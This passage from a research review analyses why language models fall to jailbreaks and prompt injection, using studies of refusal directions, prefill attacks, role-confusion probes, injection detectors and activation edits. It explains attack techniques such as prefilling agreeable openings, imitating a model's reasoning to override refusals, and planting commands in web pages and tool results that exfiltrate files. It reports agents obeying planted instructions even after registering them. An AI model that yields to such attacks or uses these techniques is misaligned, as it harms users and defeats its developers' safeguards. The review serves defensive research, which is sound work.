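where the b's are perpendicular directions. In two dimensions, b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1) would give the upper-right quarter of the plane, so (0.6, 0.8) would control refusal but so would (0.8, 0.6). The models had cones of more than one dimension, and the direction that Arditi and colleagues found is probably one of many that would have worked.

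Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because a later layer may use the value along one to compute the value along another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that stay unaffected when one of the others is removed, and found several that control refusal. If removing one direction is enough to make a model comply while the rest remain, these directions may work like switches in series, where opening any switch breaks the circuit. Different jailbreaks could then disable different directions and produce the same result. If the directions were backup copies instead, the model would still refuse after losing one, but a developer who wanted such backups would probably have to train for them.

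Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

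Removing directions, rather than adding them, suggests that refusal is less unified. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories at once suppressed refusal much more broadly. Joad and colleagues also broke the internal states down into many small features and found a core that the categories shared, plus others specific to particular kinds of refusal. Adding any of the directions strongly probably activates the core, which would explain why such different directions look alike when researchers add them.

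### When the answer has already begun

Some jailbreaks don't change the prompt. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply in an agreeable tone, and the model continues from there. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied what this attack does inside small open models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

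The model processes the prompt before it reaches the attacker's words, so its states over the prompt are identical with and without the attack. A harm probe's average score at the last prompt token was 0.975 for harmful requests that the model went on to answer and 0.055 for harmless requests. Kwon found the same combination of a strong harm signal and compliance in four models from three families. The model therefore still recognized the harm, at least while it processed the prompt.

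Kwon next looked for a direction representing the decision to refuse. The full attack succeeded too often to compare refusals with compliance, so Kwon used a weaker opening, after which the model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29. Because all 70 requests were harmful and had the same opening, the difference between the two groups' average states should mainly reflect the decision. The direction of this difference was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of 0.06. It predicted the decision poorly, with an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.640 for the harm direction. The best single direction at any layer and early position reached 0.727, but that figure is inflated because Kwon chose the direction after seeing the results. A probe that could use the whole state reached about 0.85, which suggests that the information was present but spread over several dimensions.

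The cosine of 0.06 is weaker evidence of separation than it looks. In a space with more than a thousand dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular, and a direction estimated from 70 examples is very noisy. Kwon had withdrawn an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, after a better-controlled test showed that alarming vocabulary in harmless requests had distorted the result and that harm itself was the main influence on refusal.

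Kwon also searched for a compact component whose removal would turn refusals into coherent harmful answers. Removing any one of the model's 336 attention heads, or the whole attention layer in the middle of the model, left refusal unchanged. Removing the first attention layer, or all the attention layers, ended refusals only because the output became gibberish. The search did not cover individual neurons or small features like those Joad and colleagues examined.

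This result may be compatible with that of Arditi and colleagues, who switched refusal off with a single direction, though the two seem to conflict. Kwon's main tests of directions added a direction to restore refusal during an attack, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed one from every layer and token at once. If many parts of the model produce the same signal, it could survive the loss of any one part and still disappear when researchers erase it everywhere.

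The attack was still vulnerable at a particular time. Kwon edited the model while it was writing a prefilled answer and measured the share of harmful requests it then refused. Without an edit, the model refused 7% or less.

| Edit during the answer | Refused | Refused after a comparable control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Add the harm direction throughout | 48% | 14% |
| Add the difference between the model's refusing and complying states, first half only | 74% | 0% |
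| Block early attention to the prefilled words | 24% | 1% |

Kwon varied where in the answer the harm direction was added, holding its strength fixed. Adding it over the first half restored 42% of refusals, as many as adding it throughout. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. So whether the model refuses depends mostly on the first several words of its reply.

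Without the control edits, one misleading result would have been the most impressive in the study. In that trial, Kwon replaced the model's whole state at the start of the answer with one from a harmful prompt, and refusals returned to 100%. A state from a harmless prompt had the same effect, so the edit had merely disrupted the prefilled sentence.

Kwon repeated the attention experiment on a base model, which has had no safety training, to find out whether the attack defeats a safety mechanism or only exploits the tendency to continue a text. Blocking attention to the prefilled words reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other text left it at 64%. Results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter base model. Most of the attack's effect therefore comes from ordinary text continuation. This supports part of Wei and colleagues' explanation, in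 which a refusal is unlikely to follow an agreeable opening.

The full set of experiments covered only two chat models, both under 4 billion parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the attack was weaker, and blocking attention did not clearly restore refusals. In SmolLM2, which refuses less to begin with, the decision to refuse did look like a single direction.

### The same representation in different architectures

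If refusal is this spread out, each model might be expected to organise it differently. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found a surprising amount of agreement. They compared transformers, the standard design, which uses attention to move information between tokens, with models that instead update a running summary of the text. They gave two models the same prompts and looked for the rotation R that brings one model's states xᵢ as close as possible to the other's states yᵢ:

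minimise Σ |Rxᵢ − yᵢ|², with RᵀR = I

The condition on the right means R can rotate the space but not stretch it. Lengths and angles stay the same, so the method cannot create a match by reshaping one model's space.

After the rotation, a harm probe from the transformer Llama 3.1 8B separated harmful from harmless prompts in Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has no attention, with an AUROC of 1.00. On a harder test with an unfamiliar category of prompts, it scored 0.75, and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78. When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the score fell to 0.33. They then transferred the refusal direction from one model to another and removed it there. Attack success rose about as much as when they removed the target model's own direction, and removing a random direction had far less effect. The transfer was weaker in RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and at one of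 the two places they tested in a hybrid model.

This does not conflict with Kwon's result, because two models can share the same arrangement even if it is complicated. It also does not show exactly what the models share. Bosco and Srinivasan computed their direction from harmful and harmless prompts, so it may combine recognition of harm with refusal. Models with very different designs could also learn similar concepts of harm from similar training text.

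A common representation of harm would not give models the same weaknesses either. Chang and colleagues tested 91 jailbreak templates on small models. Among pairs of models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the same template worked best against both models in only 27% of pairs. Among pairs that differed only in the random seed of their safety training, the figure was 67%. Two models might represent harm in much the same way and still differ in which wording keeps that representation from leading to a refusal.

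### Whether jailbreaks share one mechanism

Jailbreaks do not appear to have a common cause. Some keep the model from recognising a request as harmful, others weaken refusal without affecting that recognition, and a prefilled answer starts after the model has processed the request. Wei and colleagues had already described two causes of jailbreaks, which cast doubt on a common cause for jailbreaks, prompt injection and goal drift. These differences add to that doubt.

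A common component is more plausible. Removing refusal-related directions makes many models comply with harmful requests, and Chua and colleagues' training helped against several kinds of attack. But the component would have to include several directions that matter at different points in the text.

Refusal also seems unlikely to explain prompt injection or goal drift, since neither has to involve a harmful request. Joad and colleagues' safety direction did not account for all refusals, because many refusals unrelated to harm persisted after they removed it. Even for plainly harmful requests, results from chat models may not apply to models with tools.

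The tendency to continue an existing text seems a better candidate for the mechanism behind goal drift. But Kwon found that tendency in models with no safety training, so it would have to pass a version of the clamp test to count as more than a precondition for drift.

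## Probes that read who the model takes to be speaking

If refusal cannot explain prompt injection, the explanation might be that the model misjudges where text comes from. Ye and colleagues argue that this role confusion causes both prompt injection and the jailbreaks that impersonate a trusted role. Theirs is the strongest case so far that two of the three failures share a cause.

### Learning the tags from identical text

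Ye and colleagues trained their probes on 250 passages of web text for each model, repeating each passage inside every role's tags so that the probe could not identify the role from the wording. In some models the final answer always follows a block of reasoning, so they also added random filler to stop the probe from telling the roles apart by position.

For each token, the probe computes a weighted sum z for every role from the numbers in the residual stream. It then turns the five sums into probabilities:

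P(role r) = exp(z_r) / Σ exp(z_s), summed over all five roles s

If the sum is 3 for reasoning, 1 for user and 0 for the other three roles, the probabilities are about 78% for reasoning, 11% for user and 4% for each of the others. A passage's score for a role, such as its reasoning score or user score, is the average probability of that role over the passage.

The probes' training data contained no conversations. The researchers accepted a probe only if it worked on new web text and identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations.

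### Removing and contradicting the tags

Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a short conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, how to grow tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, while the user's messages scored 3% and the final answers 5%. When the researchers deleted all the tags, the reasoning passages still scored 83%, which suggests that the probe detects more than the tags. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

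They repeated the test on 200 conversations and four models, this time putting everything inside tool tags. This resembles an injection, in which text that sounds like a user arrives in a tool result. The table gives the scores for the text that users had written.

| Model | User score, correct tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
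| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags lowered the user score by 3 to 12 percentage points, but style had a far larger effect. The tags affected assistant-style text even less, and it kept an assistant score of 85% to 98% inside tool tags. The pattern held from early to late layers.

Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style feed the same internal feature, so that sounding like a role is the same to the model as having its tag. The probes alone don't quite establish this. Training a probe on identical text with different tags guarantees that it learns from the tags, but other features of the text could still affect its score later. Style may shift the internal state along the directions that the probe reads, while the rest of the model uses other directions to keep track of where the text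 came from.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* why a model might learn to rely on style. A network with only two layers could identify the source of any passage by looking back to the last genuine tag. But style works almost as well in ordinary training conversations, where short requests usually come from users and blocks of data usually come from tools. Training therefore does little to favor the more reliable method, and the difference matters only when tags and style disagree, as they do in an attack.

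Edelman and colleagues also asked models directly who had sent a passage. Every model often misidentified the sender when either the content or the formatting was misleading, but models differed in which of the two they relied on more. Role confusion therefore varies between models, and two models that both misjudge a source may need different fixes.

### From confusion to successful attacks

The probes are stronger evidence about mechanism if their scores predict what the model does. Ye and colleagues tested this with text that imitates a trusted role, the model's own reasoning. They added this text to 313 harmful requests and sent them to six OpenAI models. The models complied with at most 4% of the plain requests, but with about 60% on average when the imitation was added. The rate ranged from 17% for the most resistant model to more than 80% for three of the others.

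The attack's success depended heavily on the style of the imitated reasoning and hardly at all on the quality of its argument. Imitations that gave absurd grounds for complying succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible grounds. When the researchers had a language model rewrite each imitation in ordinary prose while keeping its argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. A model that identified the text as a user's argument should have been influenced more by the argument and less by the style.

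In gpt-oss-20b, the imitations had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the rewritten versions. Ye and colleagues then sorted all 626 attempts, original and rewritten, by reasoning score. The attack succeeded in 9% of the attempts in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. Partial rewrites gave intermediate results. One lowered the reasoning score to 65% and the success rate to 42%, and a more thorough one lowered the score to 42% and the success rate to 26%.

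These results show that style affects success, but they are weaker evidence that it works through the model's representation of roles, because rewriting a passage changes many internal states at once. Much of the rise from 9% to 90% probably comes from the contrast between original and rewritten versions. The continuation account also predicts some of the rise. Even if the model represents the source correctly, reasoning that ends in a decision to help makes a helpful answer the likely next text, much as the agreeable openings did in Kwon's experiments.

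In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues planted one command, to send a private file to an outside address, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They kept the command's wording fixed but presented it in 212 ways, some of which claimed that it came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. The score covered only the words of the command, so differences in score came from the surrounding text.

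Presentations that claim to come from a user might simply be better attacks, whatever the model's internal state. To check, the researchers fitted a regression that included both the user score U, from 0 to 1, and the claimed role:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01·U + 0.84 (if it claims to be user text) − 0.64 (if it claims to be tool text)

For a command presented as tool text, this gives a success rate of about 10% at a user score of 0.1 and 55% at a score of 0.5. The score therefore carries information beyond the claimed role, but it could still reflect some other property that makes a presentation persuasive. Settling this requires editing the model's internal state. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that a model's states distinguish instructions from data even when formatting misleads. This distinction appears at earlier layers than those where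 editing the states along the same direction changes which tool an agent chooses.

The best evidence for a common cause comes from using the same kind of imitation in jailbreaks and prompt injections. When Ye and colleagues planted an ordinary command in a web page, most agents followed it in 2% of attempts or fewer, though gpt-oss-20b followed it in 26%. Adding text that imitated the agent's reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. In the agent they probed, the command had a user score of 51% and the imitation had a reasoning score of 84%, although both had arrived as tool text. The same kind of imitation could therefore override a safety rule when placed in a user's message and the ranking of sources when placed in a web page, and it left a similar internal trace in both cases.

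### Newer models

Edelman and colleagues tested the behaviour of newer models using text that imitated a user's message in both wording and formatting. They compared how often each agent carried out a task when the real user asked for it and when the request arrived inside a tool result. This accounts for requests that a model would reject from anyone. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated workplaces for testing prompt injection. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks when the real user asked and 29.7% when the request was in a tool result. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished between the two better, with 34.8% and 22.0%.

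They also built a simpler test in which the user's task and the planted task came from the same pool of harmless chores. Neither looked suspicious, so an agent could resist only by identifying which request came from the user. The planted task succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. Both tests let the attacker insert any characters into the tool result, though a real tool might filter some of them out. Even so, the results suggest that an agent can resist familiar injections and still be poor at identifying who is speaking. The tests don't measure the internal states of the closed models, which outsiders cannot probe.

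### What role confusion leaves out

Ye and colleagues limit their claim about jailbreaks to those that impersonate a more privileged role, so it does not cover plain pretexts or requests disguised as computer code. Their account therefore unifies injection with only one family of jailbreaks, and it does so partly because they chose the family in which the attacker lies about the source of the text.

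The reasoning score of an imitation started low and rose as the model read more of it. Ye and colleagues suggest that long attacks, including many-shot jailbreaks, might also work through this gradual build-up, which would fit Anil and colleagues' results with altered speaker labels. They did not test this hypothesis and leave it for future research.

Their evidence about internal states comes from four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the links between probe scores and attack success come from gpt-oss-20b alone. They did not study goal drift. They tested whether a single planted command would divert agents from summarising one web page.

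### Why later text looks less like system text

One of their findings does suggest a connection with drift. Earlier researchers had noticed that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens in. Untagged text at the start had a system score close to 100%, and the score fell almost steadily with position. The real system message scored only about 5%. Even when it came first, its score fell quickly from token to token. The probe's training data contained no relation between position and role, so the model itself had apparently learned to treat early text as system text.

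The scores also helped predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow when the system message and the user conflicted. Across 160 such prompts, the ratio of system score to user score predicted the model's choice with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length alone. The result is moderate, but it extends role confusion to conflicts that involve no impersonation.

The charity's system message stays at the start of the agent's record, and later text cannot change the internal states of earlier tokens. The message should therefore have the same system score after six weeks as on the first Monday, so the finding doesn't imply that an agent's goal fades as its record grows. If the message's influence declines, the reason must lie in how later computation uses those states, for example because the agent's attention is spread over much more text.

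The position effect points to two narrower risks. If the system message is a long manual and the low-emission goal comes near the end, the model may give the goal too little authority from the beginning. And if the director adds a reminder of the goal as a new system message halfway through the quarter, the model may hardly represent it as system text, even with the correct tag. Both could make an agent easier to divert from its goal. To establish a link, researchers would need to measure system scores during long runs and check whether agents with low scores drift more. Arike and colleagues' drift experiments measured only behaviour, and Ye and colleagues tested the position effect on one model, with passages much shorter than a working agent's record.

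### Registering an injection and obeying it anyway

Role probes measure how the model represents a planted passage. Other researchers have asked whether the internal state shows that a planted instruction has arrived at all. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built a tool called TaskTracker, which compares the model's state before and after it reads a document:

Δ = h(user's task and document) − h(user's task alone)

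Here h is the state at the last token of the input. Subtracting the state for the task alone makes each user's own request the reference point, so the detector doesn't need a list of permitted tasks. In six models, a linear classifier trained on Δ separated clean documents from those with planted instructions, with an AUROC of about 0.99 or higher. The TaskTracker paper uses "task drift" to mean an immediate diversion by planted text. TaskTracker does not measure goal drift over many steps, which is a different problem.

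The classifier's training data contained only ordinary instructions in the wrong place, yet it also detected planted jailbreaks and harmful requests. The jailbreaks were inside documents, so the classifier only had to detect an instruction that the user had not given. If the user had typed the same jailbreak, it would have been part of the reference point. The result therefore doesn't show that jailbreaks and injections share a signal.

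Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the signal was about equally strong whether or not the model carried out the planted instruction. But it did change with what the model was told about the text. They asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise conversations full of instructions, and measured the distance between its states before and after reading. The average distance was 1.15 when they told the model only that the text was a conversation, and 0.54 when they firmly told it to ignore any instructions inside. Clean documents averaged 0.55. The state therefore seems to reflect which instructions the model might treat as its own. The researchers say it is still unclear what the states capture, and that detection from early layers may point to structural features of the text more than its meaning.

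Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect from a multi-step agent's hidden state, just before each action, whether the latest tool result contained an injection. Across eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes achieved an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 on workplaces, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from their training data. Probes on two base models did nearly as well, so models seem to acquire this signal in pretraining, before they are trained to resist attacks.

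The agents often failed to act on this signal. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the agent's written reasoning and next action in 634 turns where the probe had correctly detected an injection in Qwen3-8B. In 47% of the turns, the agent recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not defend itself successfully. In 31% it never considered the risk, and in 22% it recognised the risk and acted safely. The turns came from the settings where attacks worked best, so these shares would be different in other settings. The signal was also better for detecting exposure to an injection than for predicting the outcome. On Qwen3-8B, probes for exposure scored 0.96 to 0.98, while probes trained to predict whether the attack would succeed scored 0.83 to 0.89.

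This resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. In both cases, the model's representation of a problem may have too little effect on its behaviour. But the problem is harm in one case and an unexpected instruction in the other, so the two failures need not share a mechanism.

The exposure signal also complicates the role confusion account. Dong and colleagues measured which of two opposite statements Qwen3-8B favoured at the start of its reasoning. Its preference for the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond identified injections with an AUROC of 0.947. A model that had fully mistaken the planted text for a user's message should not be able to make this distinction. One possible explanation is that the model represents the words of the command as user-like, while its state just before the action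 also records where they came from. The agent's choice would then depend on which has more influence.

### How much of the signal is real

A probe for exposure can score well without detecting injections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, repeated Dong and colleagues' method on six models and compared it with a classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and make tool results longer, so position and length are almost enough to predict exposure.

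Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probes on harder comparisons, pairing each attack with the same moment of the same task without the injection. At the usual threshold, and in workplaces seen in training, the standard probes wrongly flagged a median of 80% of these clean versions. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices in the same format as an attack. Adding examples of both kinds to the training data cut the false alarms to 17% and 11%. The median AUROC for separating an attack from its clean version rose from 0.87 to 0.98, although it was 0.92 in unfamiliar workplaces. So models do represent injections, but the original scores are not good evidence of how clearly they do so.

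In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested whether such signals show that an injection is present or that it has influenced the model. They applied several methods to 2,000 attacks on each of two newer open models. They calculated separate AUROCs for successful and failed attacks, comparing both with the same harmless prompts. One method, PIShield, is a probe that other researchers designed to detect the presence of an injection. Another, the attention method, measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction.

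| Method | Qwen3.6: successful attacks | Qwen3.6: failed attacks | Gemma 4: successful attacks | Gemma 4: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe (system score) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Attention method | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

PIShield was best at detecting attacks that failed. An obvious injection is easy for the model to recognize, which may also make it easier to resist. The role probe was better at detecting successful attacks, which supports Ye and colleagues on two more models, though the difference on Gemma 4 was small. However, Gupta and Tembey had replaced some failed attacks with successful rewrites that presented the instruction as authoritative. These rewrites made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma 4. Their wording could raise a system score even if the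 score were unrelated to success.

The attention method separated successful attacks from harmless prompts best on both models. It measures something similar to the shift of attention towards the attacker's suffix in Arditi and colleagues' jailbreak experiment. Jailbreaks and injections may therefore also share a shift of attention away from the text that should govern the answer. The evidence is slight, because neither experiment tested whether the same attention heads are involved in both failures.

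## Experiments that edit the decision to follow an injected instruction

Agents often obey planted instructions even when probes can detect those instructions in their internal states, so researchers have also edited these states to find out which ones affect whether an agent obeys. If one state controlled that choice across many kinds of injection, it would be a good candidate for the common component that the shared-mechanism hypothesis requires.

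### A late point of control

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, searched for such a state in five open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model acted as a customer service agent for an invented company, and its system prompt told it to answer only questions about the company and politely decline everything else. The researchers then sent messages meant to pull the model out of this role. Some bluntly told it to drop the earlier instructions, while others hid the command in a role-play or split it across several sentences. Because the commands arrived in the user's message, most of these experiments concern what NIST calls direct prompt injection.

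Wen and colleagues first averaged a model's states at the last token of the prompt over runs in which it resisted an attack. For each attack the model obeyed, they then used activation patching to replace its state at that token in one layer with this average, let the model write its reply, and checked whether it now resisted. The flip rate is the share of obeyed attacks that the model resisted after the edit.

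In Qwen3-4B, a probe distinguished attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, but edits had little effect through layer 18. The share of decisions they reversed then rose steeply and peaked at about 92% at layer 24 of 36. In all five models, edits had little effect before 44% of the model's depth, and their effect peaked between 63% and 91% of the depth. In the customer service setting, the best edits reversed 77% to 92% of decisions, depending on the model.

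A probe can succeed by picking up words that are common in attacks, which makes the early signal less impressive. Wen and colleagues trained detectors on different layers and tested them on attacks in which digits replaced similar-looking letters. The detector at layer 1 caught 13% of these attacks, and the one at layer 24 caught them all. So the first layers seem to encode attack vocabulary, and later layers something closer to its meaning.

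A state in Qwen3-4B contains 2,560 numbers, but a few directions account for most of the edit's effect. Wen and colleagues found the directions along which the states from obeyed and resisted runs varied most, and moved the state towards the resistant average along those directions only:

h' = h + P(μ − h)

Here μ is the resistant average, and P keeps the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions. Editing along one direction gave a flip rate of 33% and editing along eight gave 81%, compared with 90.5% for replacing the whole state. In a slightly different version of the test, eight chosen directions gave 86%, while eight random ones gave 38%. In the Qwen models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, eight directions also achieved about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole state.

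The model's decision probably forms before layer 24. Each layer has an attention part and a second part that processes each token separately. Replacing the output of either part alone at layer 24 reversed only 21% of decisions, so most of the signal must have arrived from earlier layers. Wen and colleagues therefore call layer 24 a leverage point, meaning a place where they could intercept a signal the model had already built up.

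### Disguised attacks and the problem of refusal

The disguised attacks produced very different internal states from the blunt ones. At layer 1, the average states for the two kinds of attack were eight to nine times as far apart as those for obeyed and resisted blunt attacks, and a classifier could separate the two kinds perfectly at every layer. Even so, when Wen and colleagues inserted the average state from resisted blunt attacks at layer 30, it reversed 96.5% of the obeyed disguised attacks. We would expect this transfer if the two kinds of attack shared a component.

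The controls weaken the result. Inserting the average state from harmless questions reversed 42.1% of the disguised attacks, while a random edit of the same size reversed none. Much of the effect therefore doesn't depend on resistance. Overwriting the state with almost any state typical of the task may be enough to remove the attack's influence.

A better control used prompts that the model obeyed on some runs and resisted on others. Without an edit, the model resisted 57% of the time. Editing layer 24 with the average from resisted attacks raised this to 93%, using the average from obeyed attacks left it at 54%, and a random edit lowered it to 15%. Wording differences between obeyed and resisted attacks can't explain this pattern, because the prompts were the same.

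A harder problem is that resisting an attack in this experiment meant refusing it. The system prompt told the model to decline unrelated requests, and Wen and colleagues counted a decision as reversed when the model did so. They also tracked the decision through the layers by comparing the probabilities of "Sure" and "Sorry" as the next word. The resistant average therefore probably contains much of whatever makes a chat model refuse. The charity's assistant doesn't need to refuse anything when a supplier's email contains a planted line. An edit that made it decline the whole task would count as a success in this experiment, but the director would not get a summary.

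Wen and colleagues do not report how closely their eight directions align with the refusal direction. A close match would connect these injections to jailbreaks, but perhaps only because the task made refusal the correct response to both.

### Where the effect weakens

The table gives flip rates in Qwen3-4B for four sets of attacks, using the resistant average from each set.

| Attacks | Layer 1 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 |
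|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt commands | 4% | 16% | 91% | 88% |
| Commands after a harmless first turn | 2% | 11% | 87% | 48% |
| Varied attacks from two public collections | 1% | 3% | 12% | 10% |
| Commands inside retrieved text on 300 topics | 9% | 16% | 29% | 43% |

The effect on the varied public attacks is small but probably real, since a random edit at layer 24 reversed only 1% of them. Using the average from the customer service experiment reversed slightly more, 19%. In two other public collections, whose attacks follow more of a template, the edit reversed 70% and 66%, compared with 13% and 32% for random edits. Wen and colleagues conclude that the late location is stable and that how well the edit works depends on how varied the attacks are. Averaging over many differently worded attacks may blur the difference between obeying and resisting.

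The results for indirect injection are mixed. When the commands were inside retrieved text, the flip rate reached 43% at the last layer, but a random edit did equally well. Wen and colleagues then took a separate set of 60 such prompts and edited the model using the difference between resisted and obeyed direct attacks. At layer 24, this edit reversed 95.5% of the 44 cases in which the model had obeyed, while an edit using the set's own resistant average reversed 16%. They argue that the late site works for indirect injection too, as long as the average separates obedience from the topic of the text. This is plausible, but the edited model responded with coherent refusals, so the 95.5% may again measure how easily the researchers can make the model decline.

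The effect nearly disappeared in the settings closest to modern agents. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the best flip rate was 21%. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, the best rate was 6%, compared with 4% for a random edit. Wen and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B as an agent receiving poisoned tool results. A probe detected the attacks perfectly from the first layer, but patching did no better than a random edit at any layer. Probes trained to separate obeyed from resisted attacks reached an AUROC of 0.72 on one benchmark and 0.54 on the other.

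The agent may make its decision over many tokens, as it writes its reasoning and its command. Goal drift also happens over many steps, so a single state at a single token could hardly explain it, though a similar state might act at every step.

### Edits that work in one setting only

Yu and colleagues tested edits on longer agent runs and across different sources of text. To first find a direction for a passage's role as an instruction or as data, they placed the same command after a sentence asking the model either to carry it out or to summarise it. They varied the quotation marks around the command independently of its role. The strictest test reversed the link between quotation marks and role that was present in training. Probes still achieved an AUROC of 0.92 on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, while a classifier that saw only features such as length, position and punctuation scored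 0.51.

They then used the direction in a test of tool choice. One request called for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. Yu and colleagues ran both and copied only the part of the state along the role direction d from one run to the other:

h' = h + [(h_D − h)·d] d

Here h_D is the state from the other run, and d has length 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the swap never changed the tool at any layer up to 16. It changed the tool in 82% of cases at layer 18 and in 98% at layer 22. Copying everything except this part changed the tool in 4% to 7% of cases.

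This result is surprising because both requests were genuine instructions from the user, so the runs did not differ in the role of any text. Swapping the requests' positions along a "role" direction still swapped the tools, so the direction must carry information about the intended action by that depth. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures the model's sensitivity along the direction and does not isolate a difference in role.

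The same direction barely reduced the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workplace, from 34.6% to 33.8%. Another direction, computed from the difference between successful and failed attacks in that workplace, reduced it to 21.2%. If injections succeed because the model misjudges a role, correcting the role should have helped. This is only weak evidence against the role confusion account, because a direction computed from short artificial prompts may not capture how a model represents roles in a long record full of tool results.

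For these attacks, Yu and colleagues edited the state only when it lay further along the direction than it does on harmless inputs:

h' = h − λ · max(0, h·d − m) · d

Here m is the average position on harmless inputs and λ is the strength of the edit. If a state is at 5 and m is 3, a strength of 1 moves it back to 3. Yu and colleagues used a strength of 32, which would move it to −59, far outside the range typical of harmless text. Success on ordinary tasks changed by less than two percentage points, partly because the formula is designed to barely change states that look harmless. Editing along a random direction had almost no effect on attacks, but that edit was probably also smaller, because attacks would differ less from harmless inputs along a random direction.

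The effect of the edit depended heavily on its position. Without an edit, one set of attacks succeeded 84% of the time. Editing the state just before the agent's action reduced success to 31%, and editing the states over the planted instruction reduced it to 28%. The same edit at a random token left it at 83%. The pattern was almost the same in Llama 3.1 8B.

Directions transferred poorly between sources. A direction from simulated tool outputs cut attack success on tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but barely changed it in Slack or in a test with poisoned memory, where the agent retrieves notes stored earlier. Directions taken from those two settings did reduce attack success there, from 33.3% to 21.8% in Slack and from 62.4% to 18.5% in the memory test. Transfer was poor even between AgentDojo workplaces, where a Slack direction reduced attack success in the office workplace only from 31.2%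 to 30.5%.

The probes did not have this problem. After Yu and colleagues removed the part of the state that identified the source, the probes' AUROC for telling instructions from data fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. The model therefore distinguishes instructions from data in a similar way across sources, but the edits that stop attacks differ by source.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, found even less transfer between probes. They placed identical malicious instructions in either a user's message or a tool's description and examined two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. A probe from one channel did little better than chance on the other, and even within a channel, linear probes struggled to separate attacks from harmless texts of the same length. Patching the last token at middle to late layers did shift the models' output towards that of the attacked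 run. In the five models they tested that were built for agent use, the same content succeeded 53% of the time in a tool's description and 7% in a tool's output.

If one component accounted for all injections, an edit that stops them in tool outputs should also help in Slack. It doesn't, which is evidence against a common component even within prompt injection. But failed transfer is weaker evidence than successful transfer. A difference between averages includes anything else that differs between successful and failed attacks, such as their topics, and Wen and colleagues got good transfer only from a cleaner comparison. Yu and colleagues also moved the state along only one direction when they tested transfer, so they could have missed a component with several dimensions.

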